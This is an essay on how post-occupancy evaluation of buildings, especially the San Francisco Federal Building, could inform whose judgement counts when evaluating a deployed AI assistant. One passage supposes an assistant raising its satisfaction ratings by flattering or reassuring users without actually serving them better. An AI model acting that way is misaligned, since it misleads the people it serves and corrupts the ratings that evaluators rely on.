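# Whose verdict counts when judging whether a deployed AI system serves people well

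## What post-occupancy evaluation is, and who can judge a deployed assistant

Post-occupancy evaluation (POE) is the systematic assessment of a building after people have occupied it for some time. Evaluators ask the occupants how well the building suits them, measure things like temperature, noise and energy use, and compare the results with what the client and designers intended. Judgments of the same building often conflict. A jury of architects may give it a prize and its owner may like its low running costs, while its staff find it too hot to work in and its neighbours resent its shadow.

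AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks through ordinary conversation, can divide opinion in much the same way once an organisation deploys them. The organisation, the people who talk to the assistant and the people its answers affect indirectly may each reach a different verdict on whether it serves people well. Building researchers have spent more than half a century learning how to collect verdicts on buildings and how far to trust them, and some of what they learned may apply to AI assistants.

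### From one dormitory study to whole programmes

*The Evolution of Post-Occupancy Evaluation* (Preiser, 2001) gives a standard definition from 1988, which requires the assessment to be "systematic and rigorous" and to wait until people have used the finished building for a while. POE differs from the structural tests, soil tests and energy audits that engineers carry out on any large building, which concern the building regardless of who is in it. Preiser points out that a technically superior building can still be a dysfunctional place for people.

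Post-occupancy evaluation probably began with student housing. In the 1960s, when American universities were about to spend billions on new dormitories, the architects Sim Van der Ryn and Murray Silverstein talked to students at Berkeley and observed their habits in detail. Metropolis' *Going Beyond the Punchlist* describes the resulting 1967 study, *Dorms at Berkeley*, as possibly the first formal example of the practice. The architects found that students hardly used the shared rooms, could not adapt their own rooms and lived cut off from the rest of the campus. They proposed a more varied, mixed-use design at two-thirds of the cost. They also complained that planners had no way of learning whether their assumptions held, because the user was "the silent partner in the design process".

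According to Leaman, in *Post Occupancy Evaluation*, Americans coined the name later, in the 1970s, while a British group, the Building Performance Research Unit, preferred "building performance appraisal". Leaman reduces the activity to asking how the building is working and whether anyone intended it to work that way. Over the same period, by Preiser's account, evaluators moved from single case studies in the late 1960s to programmes covering whole systems of buildings. They could then compare buildings, although clients still commission few evaluations.

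### What an evaluation involves

Preiser distinguishes three levels of effort. In an *indicative* POE, the evaluator interviews a few people who know the building well and then walks through it. An experienced consultant can identify the main strengths and weaknesses this way in a few days. In an *investigative* POE, the evaluator judges the building against explicit criteria to understand why problems arise. The criteria come from the client's original statement of what the building had to do or, if the client never wrote one, from guidelines, performance standards and published research. In a *diagnostic* POE, the evaluator also takes physical measurements and correlates them with what occupants report, for example light levels at each desk with each person's satisfaction with the lighting. The findings can apply to other buildings.

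In 2001, Preiser put the price of an indicative study at about 50 cents a square foot, an investigative one at about a dollar and a diagnostic one at $2.50 or more. At those rates, evaluating a 20,000-square-foot office would have cost roughly $10,000, $20,000 or at least $50,000. Some diagnostic studies, including ones for the US Postal Service, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The work falls into three phases of three steps each:

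- **Planning:** the evaluator checks that the study is feasible, plans the resources and plans the research.
- **Conducting:** the team starts collecting data on site, monitors the collection and analyses the results.
- **Applying:** the evaluator reports findings, recommends actions and, some time afterwards, reviews what came of them.

Preiser considers the last phase the most critical for the client, and thinks the value of the whole evaluation lies in the ninth step, when somebody checks whether the recommended changes worked. An evaluator who stops at the seventh step has only produced a report. He also wants the findings to reach the people planning the next building, which he calls "feedforward".

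### The Berkeley survey and how to read a rank

The best-documented tool for asking occupants about their building is a web survey from the Center for the Built Environment (CBE) at the University of California, Berkeley. Its core questions cover office layout, furnishings, thermal comfort, air quality, lighting, acoustics, and cleanliness and maintenance (Zagreus, Huizenga and Arens, 2004, *Listening to the occupants*). Occupants rate each item on a seven-point scale from "very dissatisfied" (-3) to "very satisfied" (+3), with zero as neutral. Anyone who picks one of the three lowest points normally gets a follow-up page about what is wrong. The core survey takes between 5 and 12 minutes.

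The follow-up questions matter because a low score can have an unexpected cause. *A Web-Based Occupant Satisfaction Survey for Benchmarking Building Quality* (Huizenga, Laeser and Arens, 2002) describes an office in Nebraska where some areas had a newer system that supplied air through floor vents. In those areas, 55% of occupants liked the air quality, compared with 78% in areas with ordinary ceiling vents. The comments suggested that this was because some occupants had not known they could adjust the floor vents. More than half (53%) had never adjusted them. A manager who saw only the scores might have removed the system, even though the staff mostly needed instructions for using it.

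*What Have We Learnt from 20 Years of Occupant Surveys?*, published in Buildings & Cities, notes that this design makes the questionnaire far better at identifying problems than at identifying what works well, because satisfied occupants never reach the detailed questions.

A score of 2 out of 5 is hard to interpret, as Leaman points out, without knowing whether the average building scores 1.5 or 3. CBE therefore gives each building a percentile rank, which is the share of buildings in its database with a lower average score. The database held answers from more than 90,000 people in about 900 buildings when Graham, Parkinson and Schiavon (2021) analysed it in *Lessons learned from 20 years of CBE's occupant surveys*.

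A building can have a positive satisfaction score and still rank below most other buildings. *Re-Assessing Green Building Performance* (Fowler, Rauch and colleagues, 2011) evaluated 22 US government buildings with a version of the CBE survey. All 22 scored above zero on general satisfaction with the building, meaning that the average occupant of each leaned towards satisfied. But five ranked below the 50th percentile, including the San Francisco Federal Building, which was at the 13th. The effect was stronger for lighting, where all the buildings again scored above zero but 13 ranked in the lower half. Most office workers like their lighting (74% are satisfied with the amount of light, in the analysis by Graham and colleagues), so a mildly positive score is comparatively poor.

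Temperature presents the opposite problem. In *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied*, Karmann, Schiavon and Arens found that 43% of 52,980 occupants in 351 office buildings were dissatisfied with the temperature and only 38% were satisfied. Most comfort standards call for at least 80% of occupants to be satisfied. A building with typical results for this group could therefore still have more dissatisfied occupants than satisfied ones.

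Ranks are still useful, particularly at the bottom of the range. In 2023 CIBSE, the British professional body for building services engineers, tested its own office in Balham with a different questionnaire. *From insight to impact*, in CIBSE Journal, reports that the office fell within the lowest 10% of the UK benchmark, with complaints of stuffy air and poor thermal comfort, and that the institution has since moved. Star ratings for AI assistants need the same kind of context. An average of 4.1 out of 5 means little unless we know what other assistants score, or how people would have rated the receptionist who used to do the job.

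### Whose values

Benchmarks show how a building compares, but someone has to choose what to compare. Preiser notes that the word "evaluation" contains "value", and argues that evaluators must therefore state explicitly whose values they are referring to and whose values set the standard for the test. These values can differ if, for example, an owner sets a target for energy use and an evaluator asks the staff whether they are warm enough. The owner's target may then decide whether the building passes, whatever the staff say.

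Many groups could judge a building, and Preiser names investors, owners, operators, maintenance staff and, "perhaps most important of all", the end users. In *Building evaluation*, Leaman, Stevenson and Bordass (2010) assess buildings from three perspectives: how well they meet their occupants' needs, how they perform environmentally and whether they make economic sense. They write that hardly any modern buildings do well on all three, and that awards are no guide to which ones do. At the celebrated Laban Dance Centre in London, they say, the judges' praise hid how the building actually performed.

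CBE collects some of the different views separately. At the request of one of its partners, it wrote a second survey for operations and maintenance staff, who rate how easy the building is to run, and a third for the design and construction teams, who rate the process of building it. None of the three surveys goes to the neighbours, but Zagreus and colleagues explain that an evaluator can use all of them in the same building.

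### The parties around an assistant

Suppose a medical clinic uses an AI assistant to book appointments. Patients type in what is wrong and the assistant offers them a time. At least five groups could judge the result, and each roughly corresponds to a group that could judge a building.

| Party | Meaning | At the clinic | In a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation that builds and trains the AI model | The AI company whose model runs the assistant | The designer |
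| Operator | The organisation that deploys the assistant for others to use | The clinic | The owner or manager |
| User | A person who interacts with the assistant | A patient who books through it although the phone line is still open | An occupant |
| Captive user | A user who must deal with an assistant that somebody else chose | A patient with no other way to book | A visitor to a public office |
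| Bystander | A person affected by the assistant who neither runs it nor uses it | A patient who books at the desk and waits longer because the assistant has filled the early slots | A neighbour |

A *party* is any of these groups when someone is collecting its judgement. The boundaries between the groups are looser than a table suggests. A patient who likes the assistant becomes a captive user when the clinic closes its phone line, even though the software hasn't changed. Office workers are also partly captive, since their employer picked the building, but they appear on a staff list. CBE emails its invitation to the occupants, so someone who comes in once to renew a permit will probably never see it.

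Other people fit two categories or none. The clinic's receptionists resemble maintenance staff because they sort out the bookings that go wrong, but they count as users only if they work with the assistant directly. A software firm may also have built the clinic's booking product on the developer's model. Its nearest equivalent is the contractor who fits out offices that another firm designed.

Neighbours belong in the table because people outside a building can alter what happens inside it. Leaman gives the example of the Centre for Mathematical Sciences at Cambridge, where local residents were concerned about artificial light after dark. The resulting planning constraints affected how the designers ventilated the building, with unexpected effects on its performance. Bordass and Leaman (2023), in *Building Performance Evaluation and POE*, go further and treat performance in use as a matter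 of public interest, because everybody uses buildings and buildings outlast their creators' plans.

### Where the comparison is weak

There is no established method for applying post-occupancy evaluation to AI. The comparison is an analogy, so each lesson from buildings needs testing against evidence from assistants before anyone relies on it. There are good reasons to expect some to fail.

Colleagues on one floor of an office breathe air from the same ducts, so a complaint from one desk is some evidence about the next. Two patients who describe the same pain in different words may get different answers from an assistant, and neither sees the other's conversation. The average rating could be high even if the assistant fails nearly everyone who writes poor English. Assistants also change faster than buildings. A building surveyed in March is much the same when the report comes out in June,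 but by then a developer can have replaced the model behind an assistant, perhaps without the clinic noticing, so the verdict describes a product that no longer exists.

Unlike a building, an assistant talks to the people who judge it. It can raise a patient's opinion of the service by reassuring or flattering them, without finding them a better appointment. Occupants' reports are fairly direct evidence of a building's comfort because comfort is partly a feeling. Patient satisfaction is weaker evidence of whether a patient saw the right doctor soon enough, because that doesn't depend on how the patient feels.

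Assistants are easier to evaluate than buildings in one respect, because the operator can keep logs of what people asked and what the assistant replied. A building's owner has meter readings but little record of what the occupants were trying to do. With the logs, an evaluator could check a patient's memory of a conversation against the text. But the clinic holds the logs, and they are full of private medical information, so outsiders may never see them.

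Bystanders are the hardest group to include when post-occupancy evaluation is applied to an assistant. An evaluator can find a building's neighbours by their addresses, but nobody has a list of the patients who waited an extra week because of how an assistant allocated appointments. Most of those patients will not know that the assistant played any part in the delay.

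## How one building earned opposite verdicts

Most of the groups connected with the San Francisco Federal Building have left some record of their opinion of it. The building opened in 2007 at Seventh and Mission Streets, in the South of Market district, and has a narrow 18-storey office tower, a four-storey annex, a café and a public plaza. Its architect, Thom Mayne of the firm Morphosis, had won the Pritzker Prize, one of architecture's highest honours, in 2005. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides offices for the US federal government, owns the building. Slate's *Thom Mayne's U.S. Federal Building* (2008) called it "a study in contradictions" because Mayne had to combine an ambitious energy plan with a tight budget and strict security rules.

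### The architect's peers and the owner

*San Francisco Federal Building*, the booklet GSA released when the building was finished, lists the agency's three aims: to enrich the surrounding community, to provide a model of energy-efficient design and to give federal workers a healthy, productive and creative workplace.

The energy plan depends on wind. San Francisco is mild, with a steady north-westerly breeze in warm weather, and Mayne faced the long side of the tower into it. From the sixth floor up, most of the office space has no conventional cooling. Air enters through windows on one side, crosses the narrow floor and leaves on the other. In hot weather, a computer opens the windows at night to cool the bare concrete, which keeps the offices comfortable the next day. The engineers' models predicted that these floors would use less than 30,000 British thermal units per square foot a year,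 against GSA's target of 55,000.

Other professionals admired the result. A jury of 11 peers gave the building honor awards for both architecture and sustainability in GSA's 2008 Design Awards, according to McKeough's *GSA Bestows Design Awards for Federal Buildings*. GSA owns the building and also runs the awards. In the trade press, Architect's *Federal Building Challenges Traditional Office Convention* described the tower as "a model of efficient design principles".

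The measurements largely supported them. Fowler and colleagues studied 22 GSA buildings, including this one, and gave it an Energy Star score of 96, the joint highest. A typical building scores 50 on this US government rating. Its carbon emissions from energy use and commuting were 62% below the baseline, the largest gap of the 22, partly because 94% of staff came by public transport, by bicycle or on foot. It also cost about 10% less to run than a comparable building.

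Crews in a new building normally spend most of their effort on preventive maintenance. Here they answered three to four times as many service calls as they did preventive tasks, which might have worried the owner.

### The staff

GSA's booklet quotes a Labor Department employee who found the light and openness invigorating and would have found it hard to go back to a traditional office. For the survey, GSA invited 1,244 of the 1,314 occupants to take a version of the CBE questionnaire, and 497 (40%) answered. The building ranked at the 13th percentile overall, the 8th for acoustics and the 10th for lighting. It did better on thermal comfort (32nd) and air quality (46th), and was above average for cleanliness (60th).

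Forty-eight percent of respondents were satisfied with the building, the lowest share in the study. The 13% sometimes quoted as the share of satisfied staff is actually the building's overall rank. Respondents' mean score for the building as a whole was positive, but people in San Francisco's cubicles rated acoustics -1.03 on average, on a scale from -3 to +3.

The noise may be a side effect of the cooling. To let the breeze through, the designers kept partitions no higher than 52 inches and raised them eight inches off the floor. The enclosed meeting rooms have roofs that stop 18 inches below the ceiling. Conversation also carries through these gaps, and the building ranked at the 2nd percentile for communication, a category that includes being able to talk in private. That rank is less reliable because occupants of few other buildings had answered those questions. The link between cooling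 and noise is plausible but untested. Fowler and colleagues compared photographs of cubicles in several of the buildings and found no consistent reason why some were noisier than others.

The building ranked at the 63rd percentile for windows and daylight but only at the 10th for lighting, so the staff seem to have liked the windows more than the light at their desks. The lighting questions cover the amount of light, visual comfort and how much control people have over the lighting. An automatic system dims the building's lamps or turns them off when there is enough daylight. This saves electricity but gives staff less control, which could account for some of the low rank.

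Two other buildings in the study help rule out simpler explanations. The federal building in Auburn, Washington, is a converted warehouse full of open-plan cubicles, and it has the same energy score. Mayne's firm also designed the courthouse in Eugene, Oregon, which won an honor award for architecture the same year.

| | San Francisco | Auburn | Eugene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star score | 96 | 96 | 92 |
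| Satisfied with the building | 48% | 67% | 64% |
| Percentile, building overall | 13 | 49 | 47 |
| Percentile, acoustics | 8 | 70 | 81 |
| Percentile, lighting | 10 | 20 | 43 |
| Percentile, thermal comfort | 32 | 19 | 28 |
| Response rate | 40% | 74% | 38% |

Auburn matched San Francisco's energy score with much happier staff, so saving energy does not have to mean a bad office. The Eugene courthouse suggests that hiring this architect doesn't have to either, although a courthouse with 120 occupants is a very different workplace. San Francisco did better than both on thermal comfort, which is surprising for a tower with so little mechanical cooling.

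The staff also received the survey before engineers had finished commissioning the building, which means testing and adjusting its systems. The engineers were still working on the computer controls and the balance of heating and ventilation. Fowler and colleagues argued that we can learn little about sustainable design from a building that isn't fully commissioned. They left a federal building in Manhattan, Kansas, out of their main results for that reason, but kept the San Francisco building in. The faults in Kansas may have been worse, but San Francisco's low rank could still partly reflect unfinished work rather than the design.

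### The average that GSA published

*Green Building Performance* (2011), GSA's summary of the study for a wider audience, listed among its main findings that occupants of the agency's green buildings were 27% more satisfied than the national average. That figure is the mean score for the 22 buildings, 1.43, divided by the mean for the CBE database, 1.13. But the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If CBE had numbered the same seven answers from 1 to 7, the means would have been 5.43 and 5.13, and the advantage would have been 6%. The GSA buildings' lead of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale is a clearer measure.

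GSA's chart of satisfaction in each building does show San Francisco in last place, but it seems to mix two kinds of number. GSA ordered the buildings by the share of occupants who were satisfied and drew the line for the national average at 50%, which looks like the midpoint of the percentile ranking. In the figures from Fowler and colleagues, roughly 70% of occupants were satisfied in a building near the 50th percentile (67% in Auburn, at the 49th percentile, and 72% in a building in Ogden, Utah, at the 52nd). If GSA had drawn the line at 70%, five buildings would have fallen below it instead of only San Francisco.

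The average also depends on the size of the buildings. Averaged across buildings, 76% of respondents were satisfied. But the two buildings with the lowest satisfaction, San Francisco and the Census Bureau's offices at Suitland, Maryland, housed half of the people in the study. Weighting each building by its number of occupants lowers the average to 62%. That is a rough estimate, since only 18% of the Suitland staff answered, but it describes the typical worker better than the unweighted figure.

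GSA conceded that problems with lighting and acoustics had undermined satisfaction "in some cases", without naming the buildings. Its entry for San Francisco mentions natural ventilation and extensive daylighting but no complaints.

### The visitors

GSA surveyed people who worked in the building but not the members of the public who came to use its services. The best evidence about those visitors comes from King (2015), a critic who describes in *Criticism Needs Time* how he returned to the building some years after reviewing it for the San Francisco Chronicle. (Architectural Record dates the article January 2015, but it may first have appeared in 2011.) He learned that a hundred or more design enthusiasts toured the building in a typical week. Their route left out the Social Security office in the annex, a windowless room with 94 metal chairs, at least half of them usually occupied by people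 waiting for their numbers to be called.

The public used this part of the building most, and King admitted that every critic, himself included, had ignored it in 2007. They had reviewed the building "as though it were a sculpture". He also found that the café attracted few people from outside the government, partly because it had thick concrete walls to meet security rules. Visitors to the tower's three-storey "sky garden" had to go through a metal detector, show identification and sign in.

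King described the waiting room but did not report what the people in it thought. Some may have cared only about how fast the queue moved. So his article is better evidence that the reviews were incomplete than that the visitors were unhappy. King himself was still glad the city had the building.

### The neighbours

Before construction, GSA and its design team held more than 50 meetings with city agencies and neighbourhood groups. People had expected a building of no more than 120 feet, in line with the city's general plan, and worried that a large one would overwhelm the area. The tower GSA built is 240 feet tall. In return, the neighbourhood would get an open plaza, which the agency called "a welcome civic space".

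SFist (2021) reported that people in nearby residential buildings considered the plaza neglected and windswept from the start, and that in recent years it had become a drug market at night. Matt Haney, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, publicly demanded that GSA take "urgent action". According to GSA (2021), the agency held workshops with employees and neighbours in 2019, awarded a contract in 2020 and reopened the plaza on 15 December 2021. The $3 million redesign replaced crushed granite with paving and native plants, and added an eight-foot steel fence so that GSA could close the plaza at night. The neighbours welcomed the fence, even though it made the space less public.

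In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services told employees at the San Francisco Federal Building to "maximize the use of telework" because of conditions around the building, according to KTVU's *Workers at SF Federal Building told to work from home*.

The telework memo is weak evidence against Mayne's building. The district had problems before the building arrived, and Architectural Record called the surroundings "still gritty" when the tower opened. In April 2023 Whole Foods closed a large store about a block away, citing the safety of its employees. The memo came more than a year after the plaza reopened, so conditions in the area were bad even with a new design and a fence. Offices had also become used to remote work by then, which made such a memo easier to issue.

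The wind and the bare granite are fairer complaints about the design. The security rules caused some of the other problems, including the café's heavy walls, the checks at the door and the concrete benches, which doubled as barriers against vehicle bombs. A different architect would have faced the same rules but might have designed a friendlier café. Settling the rest would take crime figures from before and after the rebuilding, or a comparison with other plazas nearby.

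GSA has less of an excuse than its architect. It chose the site partly because the area needed investment, and it promised to enrich the community. An owner that sets out to improve a district takes on some responsibility for its condition. Similarly, patients who wait three weeks for an appointment may resent the clinic's AI assistant when the real cause is a shortage of doctors, but the clinic is still responsible if it promised that the assistant would shorten waits.

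### Whether architects just have different taste

Another possible explanation is that architects and the public like different buildings. Psychologists have tested this by asking both groups to rate the same ones. *The Beauty and the Beast* (Devlin and Nasar, 1989) compared reactions to houses in "high" and popular architectural styles. The architects tended to favour the high styles and the laypeople the popular ones. *Decoding Modern Architecture* (Gifford et al., 2000) used large modern office buildings and found almost no relationship between the two groups' overall ratings. Both groups preferred buildings that gave them pleasure, but largely different physical features pleased each group.

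Architects also seem to be poor at guessing what other people will like. Brown and Gifford (2001), in *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, asked practising architects to predict laypeople's ratings. The architects did badly as a group, although some did better than others. So an architect who sincerely tries to design for the public may still get it wrong, and the obvious remedy is to ask the public.

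These experiments explain why a jury and a passer-by might disagree about the steel façade. They are less help with the staff survey, because participants judged how buildings looked, not what it was like to work in them. Someone can admire the tower from across the street and still be unable to concentrate at a desk inside it. Differences in taste probably account for some of the disagreement over the San Francisco building, but not for its ranking in the 8th percentile for acoustics.

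### Different facts, aims and costs

Apart from differences in taste, people disagreed about this building because they knew different facts, wanted different things from it or faced different drawbacks. Each cause needs a different response, so it helps to identify which one is behind a disagreement.

When a disagreement comes from missing information, sharing the information should reduce it. The reviewers of 2007 had paid no attention to the Social Security office, and a design jury does not spend a year at a desk in the tower. King's second visit was a small test of whether new information changes a verdict. After seeing the waiting room, he criticised his own review but still liked the building. Missing facts therefore explain only part of the gap between him and an unhappy occupant. At the clinic, the manager may see that the assistant books 200 appointments a day, while only the patients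 know how many were with the wrong doctor. Combining what they know could settle much of that argument.

Other disagreements come from different aims and would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. The sustainability award was for saving energy, so a juror could read every complaint about noise and still think the building deserved it. A similar disagreement arose in 2004 at another building by Mayne's firm, the California transport department's headquarters in Los Angeles. Staff complained of glare, too few toilets and only four drinking fountains, all on the ground floor, for 13 storeys. *Building Puts Form Over Bodily Function*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a union representative who accepted that the designers had meant to be environmentally friendly but said the building was "not employee-friendly".

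Some people judge a federal building mainly as a symbol. Critics in the George W. Bush and Trump administrations cited the San Francisco building as too untraditional to deserve federal money, according to SFist. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Making Federal Architecture Beautiful Again* (Federal Register, 2025), that made classical architecture the default style for federal buildings. Architect's *Back to the Future?* mentioned the San Francisco building in its report on the order. Energy and acoustics scores are unlikely to change the minds of people who want classical buildings, so someone with the authority to do so has to choose between such aims, preferably openly.

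Two people can agree on the facts, and even on what matters, and still reach different verdicts because one of them bears the burden of the other's benefit. GSA saves money when the breeze cools the tower, while the staff put up with the noise. Mayne benefited from his award but did not have to work in the building. The designers deliberately gave most of the window seats to ordinary staff and put managers' offices in the interior, the reverse of the usual arrangement, but the public waiting for Social Security got no windows. A useful test is to imagine the two parties changing places. If a GSA executive would demand higher partitions after a month in a cubicle, the dispute is at least partly about who bears the burden. The same problem would arise at the clinic if an assistant saved a receptionist's wages while each patient spent an extra ten minutes rephrasing a request. More data would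 not make that fair, but the clinic could use some of the savings to keep a phone line open.

A single dispute can involve more than one of these. GSA had expected daylight to cut the tower's lighting costs by 26%. When King asked, the savings were still short of that, and the building manager put this down mainly to people not having changed their behaviour. Perhaps the staff left lights on out of habit, or cared less about electricity than GSA did. But lighting was among the things they rated worst, so they may have needed more light than the system gave them. To find out, someone would have had to measure the light at their desks and ask them.

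## Choosing whom to ask and what standard to apply

GSA surveyed staff at the San Francisco Federal Building, so even a good questionnaire could not have revealed anything about the Social Security waiting room. For the same reason, an evaluator of an AI assistant has to list the parties first, then decide what to ask each of them and what would count as a good result.

### Walking through with each group

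Evaluators can find out what to ask by taking people round the building. *A Touring-Interview Method of Building Evaluation* (Gray, Daish and Kernohan, 1986) describes a method then in use in New Zealand. People who share an interest in a building, such as its cleaners or its managers, walk through it together and comment on what they see. The groups later negotiate recommendations. Gray and colleagues suggested the method for organisations about to refurbish a building, because managers then have to make decisions about the organisation and the building together, and the groups that work there may want different things from both.

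On a tour, the evaluator doesn't have to guess the problems in advance. A cleaner may not think of a badly placed sink until she is standing in front of it, and few architects would think to put the sink on a questionnaire. Similarly, a hospital with an AI assistant that books appointments could give patients the transcripts of their own conversations and ask them to comment line by line. Receptionists could go through last week's failed bookings. It would be better to meet with each group separately, since a receptionist may say little about the assistant in front of the manager who bought it.

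Tours only work for people who can take part in them. Someone whose home is shaded by a building has little to say about its third-floor corridor, and someone affected by an AI system they don't use has no transcript to read.

### People with no part in the system

In *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), the Swiss systems theorist Werner Ulrich listed twelve questions to ask of any plan or system, which make it harder to forget the people who are affected by it but have no part in it. Nine concern the people involved: who benefits, what the purpose is and how anyone would measure success; who makes the decisions, with what resources and under what outside conditions; and who counts as an expert, on what grounds, and what guarantees that the plan will work. The last three concern those affected but not involved: who speaks for them, what chance they have to reject the planners'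 assumptions, and whose view of the world prevails when the two sides differ.

Ulrich asks each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. At the hospital, the measure of success may be the number of completed bookings, when it ought to be whether patients see the right doctor in time. Perhaps nobody speaks for the patients who book at the desk, although somebody should. Ulrich also thought ordinary people could use these questions to challenge specialists. An engineer knows more than a patient about how the model works, but has no special knowledge of whose interests ought to count.

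An evaluator who uses the questions still has to decide where to stop. A hospital's booking system affects patients' relatives, their employers, the neighbouring hospital that takes the overflow and, in some countries, every taxpayer. A workable rule is to leave out any group whose *stake*, meaning how much it stands to gain or lose, is trivial. The evaluator should write down which groups they left out and why, so that others can object.

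### Starting from people's own concerns

Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln, two American education researchers, went further in *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989) and let the parties decide what the evaluation was about. Evaluators usually take their questions from the manager who hires them, so the manager's own decisions often go unexamined. Guba and Lincoln wanted the evaluator to collect each group's claims (what they think is good about a programme), concerns (what they think is bad) and issues (points on which reasonable people disagree). Each group then responds to what the others have said, which resolves some disagreements. The evaluator gathers evidence on the rest, and the groups negotiate over what it means.

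The hospital's managers might claim that the assistant saves staff time, while patients might worry that it never lets them see the same doctor twice. People might also question whether it should ask about symptoms at all. A survey written by the managers would probably cover only staff time.

Guba and Lincoln also held that people construct the facts about a programme instead of discovering them. This is harder to accept, because whether a patient waited three weeks is not open to negotiation. But an evaluator can reject their philosophy and still use their method to choose the questions.

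A more practical objection is that the loudest groups will set the agenda. A patients' association with a mailing list can quickly collect twenty concerns, while people who speak little English may not submit any. Leaman and colleagues warn of a similar problem in housing studies, where focus groups can easily settle on certain complaints and peer pressure can dominate the discussion. They prefer individual interviews for housing, though they find that groups of peers can work well in other kinds of building.

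Individual interviews only partly solve this, because confident people are also more likely to agree to one. Asking every party the same few core questions, as CBE does with occupants, would help because a group without a prepared list would still contribute something. The evaluator should also keep a concern that only one person raised. One patient who couldn't cancel an operation may have found a worse fault than forty who dislike the assistant's tone. The evaluator can decide later how much weight each concern deserves.

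### Whose instructions the assistant follows

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents about how their models should behave, which rank some of the parties by whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. It would be convenient if evaluators could take their list of parties from these documents.

Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as "the final authority on our vision for Claude", its family of models. Anthropic recognises three "principals" whose instructions Claude acts on: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models and the end users. Operators largely control what Claude does in their products, within Anthropic's rules, and users can direct it within the operator's limits. Claude should also give weight to the interests of third parties, but they are not principals and can't tell it what to do.

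The text Anthropic published in January 2026 also gave users a few protections that operators cannot remove. For example, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere. This protection is less useful to a captive user, who may have nowhere else to look.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose current version was published on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it has been reorganised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. It too has an order of authority. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators (whom OpenAI calls "developers") direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model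 Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found this order fundamentally unchanged.

Bystanders also have interests but no authority in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The company's goals included preventing serious harm to "users or others", and under the new version models should attend to the circumstances of the people they affect. Mowshowitz reports that the top-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, now put more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information or breaking the law. Both changes could help bystanders. But OpenAI also moved one principle, that a model should control and communicate its side effects, from the top level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This may make little practical difference, given what users could already do, but side effects often fall on people other than the user who waives the protection.

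### Instructing an assistant and judging it

These rankings determine whom an assistant should obey, not whose opinion of the result is correct. An evaluator who used them to weigh opinions would in effect let the operator judge its own instructions. Suppose a hospital tells its assistant to offer the soonest appointments only at seven in the morning, because those clinics run half empty, and the assistant complies. Because the hospital outranks the patients, its satisfaction would count for more than their complaints, even if half the patients can't get there at seven.

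Authority to instruct comes mainly from responsibility. The hospital can instruct the assistant because it pays for it, controls the appointment book and has to answer for mistakes. People without that responsibility can still have authority to judge the assistant if they know something relevant or have something at stake. A patient can't order the assistant to move her to the front of the queue, and shouldn't be able to, but she knows better than anybody whether she could attend the appointment it gave her.

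OpenAI wants its models to follow its chain of command "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case", because otherwise the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. That is a fair reason for a model to follow instructions, but it doesn't justify an evaluator later ignoring the people who disagree with the result.

The two kinds of authority overlap. A patient may give the assistant one star because it refused to diagnose a rash, even though the hospital had good reason to forbid diagnosis. Judging a complaint therefore requires asking both whether the assistant followed legitimate instructions and whether those instructions served people well. With the rash, the answer to both is probably yes. With the seven o'clock appointments, the assistant followed poor instructions, so the patients have a good complaint against the hospital and a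 weak one against the developer.

### Three standards for a good result

After listing the parties to ask, the evaluator needs a standard to compare their answers with. At least three standards are possible, and an assistant can meet one and fail another.

The developer's stated intent is the easiest standard to find, because it is often public. It is also a real test, because systems can fail it. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". But such general documents don't help much in deciding how long a patient should wait for a scan. The closest equivalent to the client's brief that Preiser relies on is whatever the hospital wrote down when it bought the assistant. Either way, a system can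 do everything its makers intended and still serve people badly if they intended the wrong things.

Judging a system by a party's own aims can reveal failures that the specification missed. For example, patients may care about seeing a familiar doctor, which the hospital never thought to specify. But aims depend on expectations, so someone who has spent years waiting on hold may be delighted with an assistant that works half the time, while someone used to a private clinic may be appalled by a good one.

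The third standard is the best alternative people would realistically have had. Suppose the hospital promised that booking through the assistant would take less than ten minutes, and it takes six. The assistant meets the hospital's intent and beats the old phone line, which took patients eleven minutes. But an ordinary web form might take four minutes, or the money spent on the assistant might have paid for enough receptionists to cut the phone queue to three minutes. Comparing the assistant with the old phone line then makes it look better than it should, because the hospital had neglected that line.

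The best alternative seems the most useful of the three standards for deciding whether to keep an assistant. The parties' aims should determine what to compare, since speed may not be what they care about most. Stated intent is better for checking whether a developer or operator kept its promises.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Research on buildings provides good evidence of how much the choice of comparison matters. Fowler and colleagues compared the energy use of 22 GSA buildings with four baselines and got four different results from the same meter readings.

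| Baseline | How much better the 22 buildings did on average |
|---|---|
| National average for offices built from 1990 to 2003 | 25% |
| Regional averages for all types of building | 18% |
| GSA's own target for 2009 | 13% |
| GSA's regional averages for 2009 | 10% |

GSA's target is a standard of stated intent. Its regional averages are probably the closest of the four to an available alternative, since they describe the agency's buildings in the same part of the country. Against those averages, the advantage was less than half the 25% that Fowler and colleagues gave in their summary of whether sustainable buildings perform better. They reported several baselines and were open about the problem, writing that one of their more important lessons was that the chosen baselines "are what define the study findings". An agency's own baselines show whether a building meets the agency's expectations,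 but they make it harder to compare the building with others elsewhere.

The choice of baseline changed only the size of the buildings' energy advantage, but the choice of measure could turn their water advantage into a disadvantage. The buildings used 11% less water per square foot than the baseline on average. An earlier assessment had compared water use with the number of occupants and visitors, and on that measure most of the buildings used more than expected. Fowler and colleagues found the comparison by occupants and visitors erratic because the buildings used water for so many different purposes, so they had a reason to prefer the comparison by square foot. But an evaluator who wanted a particular result could have chosen the measure that produced it.

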